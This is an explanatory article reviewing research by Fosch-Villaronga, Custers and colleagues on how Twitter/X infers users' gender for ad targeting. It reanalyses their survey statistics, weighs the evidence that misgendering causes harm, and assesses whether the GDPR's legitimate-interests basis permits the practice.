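# Bart Custers and co-authors on gender inference by social media algorithms

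## How Twitter guesses its users' gender

Gender inference means guessing a person's gender from other data about them, such as their name, their posts or the accounts they follow. Twitter, now X, guesses the gender of users who have not stated one and uses the guess to choose advertisements and recommendations for them. In *A little bird told me your gender*, Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 109 Twitter users and examined the social and legal consequences of wrong guesses. About a fifth of those surveyed reported that the platform had their gender wrong.

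Eduard Fosch-Villaronga led the work and, according to the article's contribution statement, came up with the idea and wrote the first draft. Bart Custers, a law professor at the same Leiden University centre for law and digital technologies, supervised, took part in the investigation and helped edit the text. The other two authors were Adam Poulsen, then in computing at Charles Sturt University in Australia, and Roger Søraa, who works on technology and culture at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

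The group has written five papers on the subject. The first, *Don't guess my gender, gurl*, is a nine-page paper for a September 2020 workshop on bias and fairness in AI. *A little bird told me your gender* followed in February 2021. Three months later, Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) used the same 109 survey answers in *Gendering algorithms in social media*, this time to examine how accurate the guesses are. In November 2023 the group surveyed about 1,500 users, and it based two more articles on the results. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, focus on how people feel about the guess. (Misgendering here means that the platform records a gender which the user says is wrong.) *Misgendering algorithms* (2026) covers who gets a wrong guess and how often. The four journal articles rest on two surveys, so they are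 not four separate findings.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues define sex, gender identity and sexual orientation separately because people often confuse them in everyday speech. They define sex as the category a person is assigned at birth on medical grounds such as genitalia, chromosomes and hormones. It is usually male or female and sometimes intersex, and a medical transition can change it. Gender identity is a person's deeply held sense of their gender, though they add that gender also has social, cultural and legal aspects. Sexual orientation, which they call sexuality, is physical, romantic or emotional attraction to other people. The 2025 article adds gender expression, which is how a person presents their gender through clothing, actions and other behaviour.

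These distinctions matter when a computer guesses a user's gender. A program that reads someone's posts analyzes something close to gender expression, but the labels it was trained on usually record sex, and a user who looks up the result compares it with their gender identity. For most people, all three match.

### From words to a label

A gender classification system is a program trained to assign people to gender categories, usually only male and female. Its developers start with labeled examples, such as a large set of blog posts, each marked as written by a man or a woman. They then choose features, which are things a program can count or measure. These might be the face, hair or clothing in a photograph. In text, they are mostly words and how often each one occurs, although one system for blogs also used punctuation, fonts and emoticons. During training, the program calculates how strongly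 each feature is associated with each label. To classify a new person, it extracts the same features and assigns the category they fit best.

In 2019, for example, Park and colleagues built a system trained on posts from an online bulletin board about AIDS. According to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, women on the board used "thank", "bless", "scary" and "illness" about twice as often as men, while men used "accurate", "important", "issue" and "aches" about twice as often as women.

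Suppose a new post contains "thank", "scary" and "issue". One of the methods Park and colleagues tried, naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the ratios together. If men and women write equally many posts, and each ratio is exactly two, the odds that a woman wrote this one are

2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1,

or about 67%. The program assigns the label "female". A man who thanks people a lot and describes his illness as scary will tend to get that label too, because the program has nothing else to go on.

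The developers also have to decide whether the program labels everybody, even on weak evidence, or gives no label below a certain level of confidence. In the example, a surplus of three "female" words brings the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, so a 90% threshold would require a fourth. A stricter threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves more people without one. The accuracy a company quotes for its own system can therefore depend on how many people it leaves out.

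Besides text, social media platforms can use profile pictures and the gender of a user's connections, according to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues. Using connections assumes that people interact mostly within gendered clusters. Many systems combine several of these signals. Outsiders cannot check which ones X uses, or how heavily it relies on them, because they have no access to the code.

The accuracy figures that the 2021 articles cite are dated, but they roughly show what was possible when Twitter began guessing gender. Kosinski and colleagues (2013) predicted gender from Facebook likes with about 60% accuracy from a single like, 70% from five and 93% from roughly 250. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a single like improves the guess very little. The researchers tested their model on pairs of one man and one woman, so 93% is how often it could tell which was which, an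 easier task than labelling users one at a time.

Accuracy was lower for tweets. Fink and colleagues (2012) used single words, hashtags and psychological measures derived from the text, and correctly identified the gender of 80% of Twitter users. Lopes Filho and colleagues (2016) tried three kinds of classifier on 60 features of style and structure, and reached between 62% and 68% accuracy. These studies predate large language models, so their results are not an upper limit on what a system could infer from the same posts today.

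### Twitter's guess, from 2012 to 2020

In October 2012, Twitter product manager April Underwood announced that advertisers could target their campaigns at men or women. In *Gender targeting for Promoted Products now available*, she explained that the feature was hard to build because Twitter did not ask people for their gender and some people "don't identify themselves by gender anyway". The company therefore inferred gender from public signals such as profile names and the accounts a user followed. In Underwood's example, a beauty brand could show a new line of cosmetics only to women.

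Underwood said that a panel of human testers had found the predictions more than 90% accurate worldwide. Underwood also said that Twitter made no prediction when it could not predict a user's gender reliably, so advertisers could not target those users by gender.

The 90% figure looks better than the published results for tweets, but it measures how often testers agreed with the program's label, which is not what a user would mean by accuracy. The testers were outsiders who probably judged from the public profile, so they would have had much the same cues as the program: a name, perhaps a photograph, and a list of followed accounts. If a woman has a first name that is usually a man's, the program may label her male and a tester who sees the name may agree, so the prediction counts as correct. It would also count as correct if the program and the tester both labelled a non-binary user, someone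 whose gender identity is not exclusively male or female, as female.

A tester might also misread a profile that the program got right, so agreement with testers is not necessarily higher than agreement with users. But it cannot replace agreement with users as a measure of accuracy, especially for people whose profiles give a misleading impression. If the panel checked only accounts with a prediction, the threshold had already excluded the harder cases. Underwood's post gave neither the number of accounts tested nor the share that Twitter left without a label.

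Users had little occasion to discuss Twitter's guesses about them until May 2017, when it added a settings page showing some of what it had collected or inferred. Notopoulos's BuzzFeed News article, *Twitter Has Been Guessing Your Gender And People Are Pissed*, reported that some people were angry to find a gender on file that they had never given. *Twitter knows your age, gender, salary and interests*, in IBTimes UK, described the gender guesses as often wrong and the age guesses as off by decades.

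Notopoulos was fairly relaxed about the practice itself, noting that websites commonly infer gender for advertising and that Twitter at least let people replace the guess with any term they liked. Google offered only male, female and "rather not say". Facebook also had a free-text field, but gender had always been part of its profiles, whereas Twitter had never asked for it. Notopoulos thought that discovering the guess could upset trans and gender-nonconforming users whether or not it was right.

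The complaints came back in April 2020, after the writer Lee Mandolo found the same setting. The news site Input covered the story in *Twitter is guessing users' genders to sell ads*, now on Inverse's site. The reporter, who is non-binary, looked up the setting and found the label "female". Twitter was reportedly looking into it. Press stories like these show that wrong guesses happened but can't show how common they were, since people with a correct guess had no reason to post about it. Fosch-Villaronga and the three co-authors put their survey online about a month later.

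### What X does now

Twitter, now called X, still infers its users' gender. In a supplement to its privacy policy, X states that it makes inferences about accounts, "such as interests, age, and gender", and uses them for advertising, recommendations, suggestions of accounts to follow and the ranking of posts in the timeline. It lists far more data behind these inferences than the names and followed accounts used in 2012, including public posts, contact details, location, clicks on links, cookies, data from advertising partners and which accounts a user exchanges direct messages with. X argues that without such inferences people would have a harder time finding content that interests them and advertising would be worth less to its customers. In Europe, its legal basis for the inferences is its "legitimate interests", which does not require the user's consent.

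X's *Geo, gender, language, and age targeting*, a help page for advertisers, gives a slightly more technical account. It explains that the company takes the gender that some users have provided and extends it to others with similar accounts. This is a gender classification system in the sense described above, and its labelled examples come from the users who provided their gender. Those users may differ from the ones who left the field blank. Advertisers can target users of any gender, only males, or only females. They cannot separately target users who entered something else.

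X's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists the information people supply for an account, including a display name, an email address or phone number, a date of birth and a display language, but not gender. A user who has told X their gender has therefore most likely done so in the settings, on the same screen that displays X's guess.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues reported in November 2025 that to reach that screen on a desktop computer, the user has to click "More", then "Settings and Privacy", "Your Account" and "Account Information", and then enter a password. According to a note beside the gender, if the user has not specified one, this is the gender X has associated with the account "based on your profile and activity", and X will not display it publicly. The researchers found no way to reach the information in the mobile app.

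Custers and co-authors read the five steps needed to reach the setting as a sign that X is deliberately hiding it, and they write that access has become harder over time. The second claim holds for the mobile app, if the setting was ever available there, but it looks doubtful for the desktop. The directions that Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues gave their respondents in 2020 were longer and required entering the password twice. Requiring a password before showing account details is also ordinary security practice. Still, a setting can be hard to find even if nobody meant to hide it, and many respondents in the 2023 survey were surprised that the platform had guessed their gender.

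X says users can always review and change what it has inferred about them. It says they may also come across its guess about their gender through the "Why am I seeing this ad?" option on every advertisement, which can show that the advertiser targeted an inferred gender. Few people are likely to look there for this information.

In 2021 Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues wrote that users could correct the gender Twitter inferred for them, but could escape the inference only by switching off personalisation. Turning off the setting for personalisation based on inferred identity would probably not remove the gender label, because that setting does not involve gender. X's *About personalization based on your inferred identity* explains that the setting controls whether X links an account to other devices, email addresses and phone numbers that seem to belong to the same person.

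## How often the guess was wrong

Fosch-Villaronga and his three co-authors began their 2020 survey suspecting that Twitter's system might label gay men female more often than it did straight men. Radio, film and television have often portrayed gay men as feminine, and the system could have picked up the same stereotype.

### The 2020 survey

Fosch-Villaronga shared the survey on Twitter, and 109 adults completed it between 22 and 26 May 2020. It had five questions. Respondents gave their sexual orientation, gender identity and pronouns, and said whether they had ever told Twitter their gender. They then followed instructions for finding the gender on their account and reported whether it was correct.

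Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found that 21 of the 109 people (19%) had the wrong gender on their account. They included 2 of 25 straight men (8%), 6 of 24 gay men (25%) and 6 of 37 straight women (16%). Based on the difference between gay and straight men, the researchers wrote that "our hypothesis was confirmed".

Eight men with wrong labels are too few to confirm that gay men are mislabelled more often than straight men. The researchers give no significance test for this comparison, but the published counts are enough to run Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. If sexual orientation made no difference and the eight wrong labels fell on the 49 men at random, a split at least as unlikely as six to two would still happen about 14% of the time (two-sided p = 0.14), well above the usual 5% threshold. The result also depends heavily on a few answers. If seven gay men and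 one straight man had reported wrong labels, p would be 0.02, and with five and three it would be 0.46.

Twitter may well have mislabelled gay men more often, but this survey can't establish that. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues were more careful in the companion article on the same 109 answers. They introduced the same percentages with "although not apparently correlated", and noted that, "contrary to our hypothesis", gay men were not the only ones with wrong labels.

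Both articles also state that Twitter got women wrong more often than men, but the rates are nearly the same (9 of 50 women and 9 of 55 men). The gap is larger for sexual orientation. Twitter mislabelled 13 of the 47 respondents who were not straight and 8 of the 62 who were. A chi-squared test on those counts falls just short of significance (p = 0.053). But the group that was not straight includes all four non-binary respondents, who account for three of its 13 wrong labels. Without them, the gap narrows to 23% against 13%.

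The researchers report inconsistent figures for the four non-binary respondents. Their table shows that three of the four had a wrong label, but it gives the rate as 100% instead of 75%. The researchers repeat the 100% figure in the conclusions of both articles. The fourth person may have typed in their own gender, which Twitter allowed.

A more serious problem is that the 19% does not measure how often Twitter guessed wrong. Only 24% of respondents said they had never told Twitter their gender. Another 15% (16 people) said they had, and 61% did not know. If a user entered the correct gender, we can't use the label to judge how accurately the system guesses. Leaving out the 16 gives 20 wrong labels among 93 people, or 22%. If a third of those who did not know had also entered their gender, and all of their labels were right, leaving them out too would raise the error rate to about 28%.

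One of the 16, a non-binary person, had a wrong label despite having told Twitter their gender. The researchers suggest that some of the 16 may have misremembered, or that Twitter sometimes replaces what a user has entered. Some people who discussed the survey on Twitter said that the platform used to have their gender wrong and now had it right. The survey recorded each label only once, so it could not detect such changes.

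Recruitment, on the other hand, probably raised the figure. The researchers acknowledge that LGBTQ+ people were overrepresented, perhaps because of the researchers' own Twitter networks or the topic's appeal to people with similar experiences. People annoyed by a wrong label also have more reason to fill in a survey about wrong labels. The 19% may therefore be too low for Twitter's guesses about these respondents but too high for Twitter users in general, and the survey offers no way to work out by how much. The researchers called it a pilot meant to confirm that wrong guesses occurred at all, and 109 answers were enough for that.

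### The 2023 survey

For the second survey, in November 2023, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recruited people with a working X account through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. This was a clear improvement, because people who sign up for paid surveys have less of a personal stake in the topic than people who click on a link about it in their feed. But the participants were still not a cross-section of X's users. Their average age was 31, and 61% lived in Europe, 28% in Africa and only 5% in North America. The survey was available only in English.

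The researchers also tried to separate guesses from genders that users had supplied. They asked respondents whether they had specified a gender when registering, and counted wrong labels only among those who did not say they had. These people logged in, looked up the gender on their account and said whether it was right.

This still relies on memory, and the question is odd because X does not appear to ask for a gender when people sign up. Yet only about 722 of the 1,553 respondents remained in this part of the analysis, so about half must have recalled giving their gender at sign-up. Some may have entered it later in the settings, and others may have been thinking of another site. The analysis therefore probably left out some people whose gender X had guessed, and may have kept some who had given theirs and forgotten.

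Of these 722 people, 72 (10%) had a wrong label. The rate was 13% for women (47 of 367) and 7% for men (25 of 355). The overall result is close to Twitter's 2012 claim of more than 90% accuracy, although Twitter checked its guesses with outside testers.

These two groups appear to be based on sex, because they include people who identify as neither a man nor a woman. The researchers therefore ran the comparison again without anyone who identified outside the binary. In this second comparison, 26 of 339 women (8%) and 13 of 341 men (4%) had a wrong label.

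Subtracting the second set of counts from the first shows that 33 of the 42 people the researchers removed (79%) had a wrong label, a figure the article does not give. These 42 made up 6% of the group but had almost half of all the wrong labels. For everyone else, X's error rate was just under 6%.

| Group | Wrong label, 2020 survey | Wrong label, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 21 of 109 (19%) | 72 of 722 (10%) |
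| Women | 9 of 50 (18%) | 26 of 339 (8%) |
| Men | 9 of 55 (16%) | 13 of 341 (4%) |
| Outside the binary | 3 of 4 (75%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| Straight | 8 of 62 (13%) | 24 of 457 (5%) |
| Not straight | 13 of 47 (28%) | 48 of 265 (18%) |

The drop in the error rate from 19% to 10% may mean that X improved its guesses, that the 2020 survey attracted people who already knew their label was wrong, or both. The mix of sexual orientations does not explain much of the drop, because the share of respondents who were not straight was similar in the two surveys (43% and 37%) and the error rate fell among straight people too.

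### Sexual orientation or gender expression?

The 2023 survey seems to support the idea that sexual orientation matters to how often the guess is wrong. People who were not straight had a wrong label more than three times as often as straight people, and with this many respondents chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference was larger still for gender identity. Of cisgender respondents, whose gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth, 6% had a wrong label, compared with 40% of the others (34 of 86).

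The two comparisons overlap because many people who are not cisgender are also not straight. In the 2020 survey, none of the four non-binary respondents was straight. The researchers used logistic regression to separate gender identity from sexual orientation, which estimates how much each trait changes the odds of a correct label while holding the others constant. The models also adjusted for age, continent, time spent on X and what people mainly used it for.

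A negative coefficient for a trait means lower odds of a correct label. With sexual orientation as the only trait of interest, its coefficient was −1.29, which means the odds for a person who isn't straight were about 28% of those for a straight person. Adding gender expression and sex to the model shrank the coefficient for sexual orientation to −0.48, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.17). In that model, gender expression, coded as cisgender or not, had a coefficient of −2.00 (p < 0.001).

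For example, if a straight, cisgender person has a 95% chance of a correct label, the odds are 19 to 1. A coefficient of −2.00 multiplies those odds by 0.14, which lowers the chance to about 72%. A coefficient of −0.48 multiplies them by 0.62, which lowers it only to 92%.

The model with gender expression fitted the data almost as well as the one that combined gender expression, sexual orientation and sex. The AIC, a common measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, is better when lower. It was 401 for the model with gender expression, 436 for the one with sexual orientation, and 400 for the combined model.

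This weakens the 2020 hypothesis, since being gay may matter little in itself. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues suggest that gender expression "mediates" the effect of sexual orientation. On that reading, some gay men present themselves in ways the system associates with women, so it labels them as women. The hypothesis would then survive in a modified form, and holding gender expression constant would hide the process it describes.

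A simpler explanation is that non-binary people are seldom straight, and a system that only has the labels male and female will get most of them wrong whatever their sexual orientation. The regression cannot separate these explanations, but the results for the 42 people outside the binary make the simpler one look more likely. They had 33 wrong labels, and the whole group of 86 who were not cisgender had 34. If all 42 belong to that group, which seems likely but is not stated in the article, the other 44 would have had one wrong label between them, a slightly lower error rate than for cisgender respondents.

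Sexual orientation may still have an effect, because the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of a correct label to a small increase. The 2025 article also groups gay men with lesbians and bisexual, asexual and questioning people, and it gives no figures comparing gay men with straight men, the comparison behind the original hypothesis.

### Does X get women wrong more often?

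The evidence that X mislabels women more often than men is weaker than the evidence about people outside the binary. The researchers ran five comparisons between groups, and each added comparison raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. After this correction, the difference between women and men is no longer significant, as its p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.07, or from 0.046 to 0.23 when people outside the binary are excluded. The other three comparisons remain clearly significant.

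The researchers also applied the Holm correction, which gives the same overall protection against false positives but is less strict with individual results. Under Holm, the sex difference is significant both times (p = 0.028 and 0.046), so failing Bonferroni does not rule it out. But 0.046 is only just below the 0.05 threshold, and if just one of the 26 women with a wrong label had answered differently, p would have been about 0.06. In the combined regression, the coefficient for being female was −0.50 and not significant (p = 0.09).

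Women may well get wrong labels about twice as often as men, as the raw percentages suggest. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues go further and conclude that gender classification systems "systematically" misclassify women and LGBTQ+ people. For women, the data support a weaker claim: they are probably misclassified more often than men, by a few percentage points. The 2020 survey found almost no difference between women and men, but it was too small to be strong evidence.

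### Numbers that do not add up

Several of the counts in the 2025 article contradict each other. The abstract gives a sample of 1,523 and the methods section 1,553, and the exclusions listed in the methods section do not produce either number. The stated size of the LGBTQ+ group is 269, but the article reports 240 members with a correct label and 50 with a wrong one, a total of 290. The stated size of the comparison group is 444, but its counts add up to 451.

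The researchers also report that 52 cisgender respondents had a wrong label, but the number should be 38, because 599 of the 637 had a correct one. The 52 is probably a copying slip, because it is also the number of *non*-cisgender respondents with a correct label. Recomputing the chi-squared statistic with 38 gives exactly the published value of 91.52, so the slip did not affect the test. The errors in the LGBTQ+ counts are harder to trace, but they barely affect the result. Whichever totals are right, about 5% of one group and 17% to 19% of the other had a wrong label.

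### How other companies' guesses compare

Other researchers have checked the guesses of Google and of data brokers, companies that sell information about people to advertisers. In *How effective is third-party consumer profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) report three field tests of the profiles that brokers build from people's browsing. In one test, they asked brokers for the gender of survey panel members, using the members' browser cookies. One broker was right for only 27.5% of 1,396 cookies.

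Google does much better. Its Ad Settings page used to show users the gender and age Google had inferred about them. *The accuracy of the demographic inferences shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared these inferences with the answers of 501 survey participants. Google often displayed no guess, but the guesses it did display were typically correct, as one would expect from a system that leaves out the people it is unsure about.

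Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time*, summarise the 2018 results less favourably, as never more than about 75% accurate. Both descriptions can be true if a missing guess counts as wrong. For their own study in late 2022, they recruited Americans through Prolific and had them run a browser extension for a week. The extension saved a copy of the person's Google profile after every fifth web page they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants to report the label correctly.

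Google had the right gender for 145 of 152 participants, or 95%. The researchers had already dropped two others whom Google labelled sometimes female and sometimes male. All the participants were signed in to Google, and some had probably told the company their gender, so the 95% has the same weakness as the 2020 Twitter figure, because it mixes guesses with information that users supplied.

The errors followed much the same pattern as in the 2023 survey of X users. Google was right about 90 of 92 women and 55 of 56 men. It was wrong about all four non-binary participants.

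## Why a wrong guess matters, and whether gender can be guessed at all

A system that chooses only between male and female cannot label a non-binary person correctly, however much data it has. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues made this point in 2021 as part of a broader argument that gender "cannot be objectively recognized" at all.

The argument is roughly that gender identity is internal, so only the person concerned knows it directly. A gender classification system has only outward signs to go on, and it matches them to patterns, many of which are stereotypes. It mislabels anyone who doesn't fit the stereotypes, and it mislabels non-binary people whether they fit or not. On this argument, the system at best sorts people by how much they resemble other men and women.

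Most of this is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because a trait can be internal and still be predictable. Sexual orientation is at least as internal as gender identity, and the same article cites a finding that Facebook likes predicted it with about 88% accuracy for gay men and 75% for lesbians. In the 2023 survey, X had the right gender for about 94% of the people who identified as men or women. Guesses that accurate must be based on something related to gender identity, even if they work only because identity, expression and sex match for most people.

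The argument does imply that users decide whether a guess about their gender is correct. If X classifies a user as male and she says she is a woman, nothing in her posts could show that X was right. Keyes (2018) goes further in *The Misgendering Machines*, a review of research on recognising gender from faces. Keyes argues that self-knowledge comes first in defining gender, so a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms".

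This is a good objection to *defining* someone's gender, but a prediction doesn't have to do that. A platform could make a guess, show it to the user and drop it if the user disagreed. X comes closer to what Keyes describes, because it puts its guess in the same field as the gender a user would supply and acts on it until the user finds the setting and changes it.

Other researchers avoid the problem by predicting the gender that other people would probably perceive. This is the stated target of *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), which uses names and countries to infer the gender of people on a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The target makes sense in a study of bias, because people discriminate according to what they perceive. X can't defend its guesses this way, because it presents them as the user's own gender.

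### Two labels and a free-text box

Twitter let users type in their own term for their gender, so it could store a non-binary gender if the user supplied one. Its own guesses apparently did not include non-binary genders.

A system with two labels is wrong about every non-binary person it labels, but it could leave them unlabelled, as Twitter said in 2012 that it did with anyone whose gender it could not predict reliably. However, a confidence threshold will not pick out non-binary users in particular. If a non-binary person writes and follows accounts much as most women do, the system may assign the label "female" with high confidence.

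*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. A system that labels a trans man female denies that he belongs to the gender he identifies with, while one that labels a non-binary person female leaves out their gender altogether. Better training data might correct the first error, but the second will remain as long as there are only two labels.

The assumption that there are two genders comes from the research behind such systems. Keyes examined 58 papers on recognising gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017, and found that 94.8% treated gender as binary and 72.4% as something that cannot change. When one system tagged a face as female, its puzzled developers suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they did not consider that the person might be trans. These papers concern photographs, so they are little evidence of how X analyses posts, but they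 show that researchers in the field rarely questioned the two categories.

### The evidence of harm

In their 2021 article, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite Keyes to say that misgendering causes rejection, damages self-esteem and makes people feel more stigmatised. Keyes was summarising studies of people misgendered "by people", for instance by someone who calls a woman "he", but they leave out that qualification.

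The difference matters because X's label is not public and many users don't know it exists. People can't feel rejected by a label they have never seen, but they can still notice its effects in the advertising they are shown. Keyes gives the example of a billboard that switches to dresses as a trans man walks up to it, and a badly targeted advertisement on X could have a similar effect.

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, three of whom worked in technology, about systems that infer gender from faces, bodies or voices. The interviews lasted nearly an hour and a half on average. Seven participants thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be about the same and three thought it would be better.

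Some of the seven said a computer's guess would feel more objective, and one described it as "a more precise mathematical analysis of me". Others pointed out that you can correct a person but may never learn how a machine has classified you, which is particularly true of X. Among those who preferred the machine, one said she would just think "this machine is stupid" and blame its designers.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that "many individuals" find automatic misgendering more harmful. Seven people are weak support for that claim, especially as all 13 interviewees were responding to imagined scenarios and none had experienced automatic misgendering in the study. The interviews are better evidence of why a wrong label might hurt than of how often or how badly it does.

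For *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024) ran an online survey in which participants submitted a photograph of their face to a program that labelled them a man or a woman. Participants then rated their discomfort and said whether they agreed with each of three statements: that a machine's mistake was worse than a human's, that it was better, and that there was no difference. Many strongly agreed that it was worse, but almost as many answers favoured the other two views.

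The article's text does not give the number of participants, and one result casts doubt on the rest. People who agreed that a machine's mistake was worse also tended to agree that it was better. Beretta and colleagues interpret this as consistency, but the two statements contradict each other. Some participants may have misread the questions or agreed with everything. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the findings don't settle whether a machine's mistake is worse or better.

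Stereotyping can do harm even when the guess is right. If X correctly labels a woman female because she posts about cooking, it has still relied on a stereotype. She may then see more advertisements aimed at women, and if she clicks on some of them, her clicks seem to confirm the label. Custers had written about such self-fulfilling prophecies in earlier work on profiling. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2017) as evidence that programs can strengthen a bias. That study found that image-recognition models exaggerated the link between women and cooking in their training data. Neither survey looked at what users saw as a result of their label, so whether anything similar happens on X is an open question.

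Loss of autonomy is the easiest of the claimed harms to defend, because doing so doesn't require evidence that users are distressed. X decides something personal about its users without asking them, whether or not it decides correctly. How much this matters is a moral question, though knowing what users think helps.

### What users think of the guess

In the 2023 survey, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked respondents whether Twitter should assume their gender, with answers on a seven-point scale. They also asked how respondents felt about being unable to remove gender from Twitter. Respondents answered in their own words, and three researchers rated the answers on another seven-point scale, from very negative to very positive. For example, they rated "I hate it" as very negative and "Not happy" as negative.

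The researchers did not calculate how often the coders agreed, and some of the distinctions they drew were slight. "It doesn't bother me" was coded as neutral, but "it's not a problem for me" as slightly positive. Such choices affect the results because the main percentages leave out neutral answers.

Among people who took a side, 74% were against Twitter assuming their gender and 78% felt negative about being unable to remove it. About a quarter of respondents were neutral on the first question, so roughly 56% of the whole sample opposed the guess. We can't do the same calculation for the second question because the published figures conflict: one table shows 6% of those with a view feeling strongly, while another shows 39% of respondents doing so. The wording may also have encouraged negative answers, since "assume your gender" sounds like a complaint and the second question draws attention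 to an option people lack.

The researchers estimated that users with a wrong label had 68% lower odds than other users of giving a more favourable answer about being unable to remove their gender, after adjusting for sex, sexual orientation, age and use of X. For instance, if 21% of correctly labelled users felt positive about this, about 8% of otherwise similar misgendered users would. The odds of a more favourable answer on whether Twitter should assume gender at all were 37% lower, but that estimate is much less certain, since its standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 59%.

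Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude that correctly gendered people are indifferent to the practice, or mostly "fine" with it. Many were, but this can't be true of the group as a whole. More than 800 respondents opposed the guess and only 72 reported a wrong label, so most of the opposition must have come from people who had not reported one. Better guesses would not satisfy them. The written comments suggest this is because many objected to the loss of privacy or to being profiled.

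Respondents also mentioned harm in their comments, but mostly harm to other people. One wrote "I'm not transgender so this doesn't bother me" and then imagined how a trans person might feel. The researchers present such remarks as examples of the idea that misgendering "produces tangible and measurable harm upon individuals". But the survey measured attitudes, not harm, and a person can strongly disapprove of a practice that has never hurt them. One respondent did write about their own label, which was male. They posted mainly about research and politics, and asked, "is twitter implying that these are male activities and not female?"

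### Asking, guessing better or not guessing

In 2021 Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommended that Twitter ask users for their gender and, if they declined to give it, not infer it without their consent. The same article called for gender classification systems that "account for diversity and inclusion". These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can recognise gender from the outside, a more inclusive system can't either.

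The obvious way to make a system more inclusive is to add a third label. Beretta and colleagues mention a face classifier with a non-binary category whose best version reached about 92% accuracy. But because non-binary people are a small minority, even a fairly accurate system is unreliable when it applies that label.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of 100,000 users are non-binary, and that a system correctly flags 90% of them as non-binary but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 900 of the 1,000 non-binary users and 4,950 of the other 99,000. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged users, or about 15%, are non-binary. For at least half of the flagged users to be non-binary, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of the others.

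A single label would also have to cover many different identities. A technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed thought that adding categories would not solve the problem, because appearance does not accurately indicate gender.

If a third label worked perfectly, X would hold a list of its non-binary users, including some who had told nobody. Several of Hamidi and colleagues' participants feared that such technology could be used to track trans people, and one worried that people who were outed could lose their jobs or be put in physical danger. Greater accuracy reduces misgendering but makes this kind of exposure more likely.

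*Interact and React* (2025), a study of people who work on a user interface tool, infers some users' gender from their names but labels people non-binary only if their profile indicates it. It identified 566 non-binary users this way. Anyone without a clear indication of gender goes into a separate "anonymous" group. This approach avoids exposing people who have kept their gender private, but it misses non-binary people whose profiles don't indicate it.

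Platforms can also rely on users to correct mistakes, as X already does. But users first have to know about the label and find it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that users then have to disclose more about themselves to correct it. That is a poor remedy for someone who never wanted X to know their gender.

Keyes suggests asking whether gender is needed. An advertiser who wants to reach people interested in make-up can target that interest directly. The audience will still be mostly women, so this does not get rid of gendered advertising, but it includes men who like make-up and leaves out women who don't. X also doesn't have to record anyone's gender.

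If a platform does want to know a user's gender, asking is the only one of these methods that takes the user's own answer as correct from the start. Hamidi and colleagues recommend letting people describe their gender in their own terms, change it later or opt out. The drawback for X would be incomplete data, because under the 2021 proposal the field would stay empty for anyone who neither answered nor agreed to a guess.

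## Whether European law allows the guess

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a company needs a legal ground for using data about people. Consent is one ground, but X (formerly Twitter) relies on another, "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking for consent. In 2021 Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues called this choice "controversial" and doubted that Twitter could justify it.

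### Legitimate interests

They took the test from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator. The company must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to achieve that interest, and balance the interest against the rights and freedoms of the people concerned. If it fails at any step, it needs a different ground.

X can probably pass the first step. In 2021 Twitter said it inferred gender to tailor content, keep the platform safe and enjoyable, and offer well-targeted advertising. Under the GDPR's preamble, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest.

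Necessity is harder to judge. The researchers called it "questionable" whether Twitter needed these inferences, but did not develop the point. The obvious objection is that X could choose advertisements by users' interests instead. X could reply that some advertisers want to reach women, and that only data about gender gives them that audience. The result therefore depends on how one describes the interest X is pursuing. If it is showing people relevant advertising, guessing their gender is only one of many ways to do that. The guess becomes necessary by definition if the interest is selling audiences sorted by gender, but almost any use of data would pass the test if the interest could be described that narrowly.

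By 2025 the group was more definite. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues wrote that "legal scholars" regard legitimate interests as a "contentious and not justified" basis for inferring gender. Their only source for this is their own 2020 workshop paper, so the citation adds no independent support.

The survey evidence is mainly relevant to the balancing step. In 2021 the researchers argued that Twitter had struck the wrong balance because few respondents had supplied their gender, some groups got more wrong labels than others, and the remedies were too weak for the harm. The first reason is weak, since the legitimate interests basis exists to allow data use without consent. The 2023 survey strengthened the second, as people outside the binary received almost half of the wrong labels.

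The respondents' surprise may matter more than the error rate. According to the UK guidance, legitimate interests suit uses of data that people would reasonably expect and that have little effect on their privacy. Many respondents did not expect X to guess their gender. X could answer that the label is not public, is usually right and mostly affects which advertisements a person sees. Neither survey measured the label's effects, so the surveys can't show how much weight a court should give those effects.

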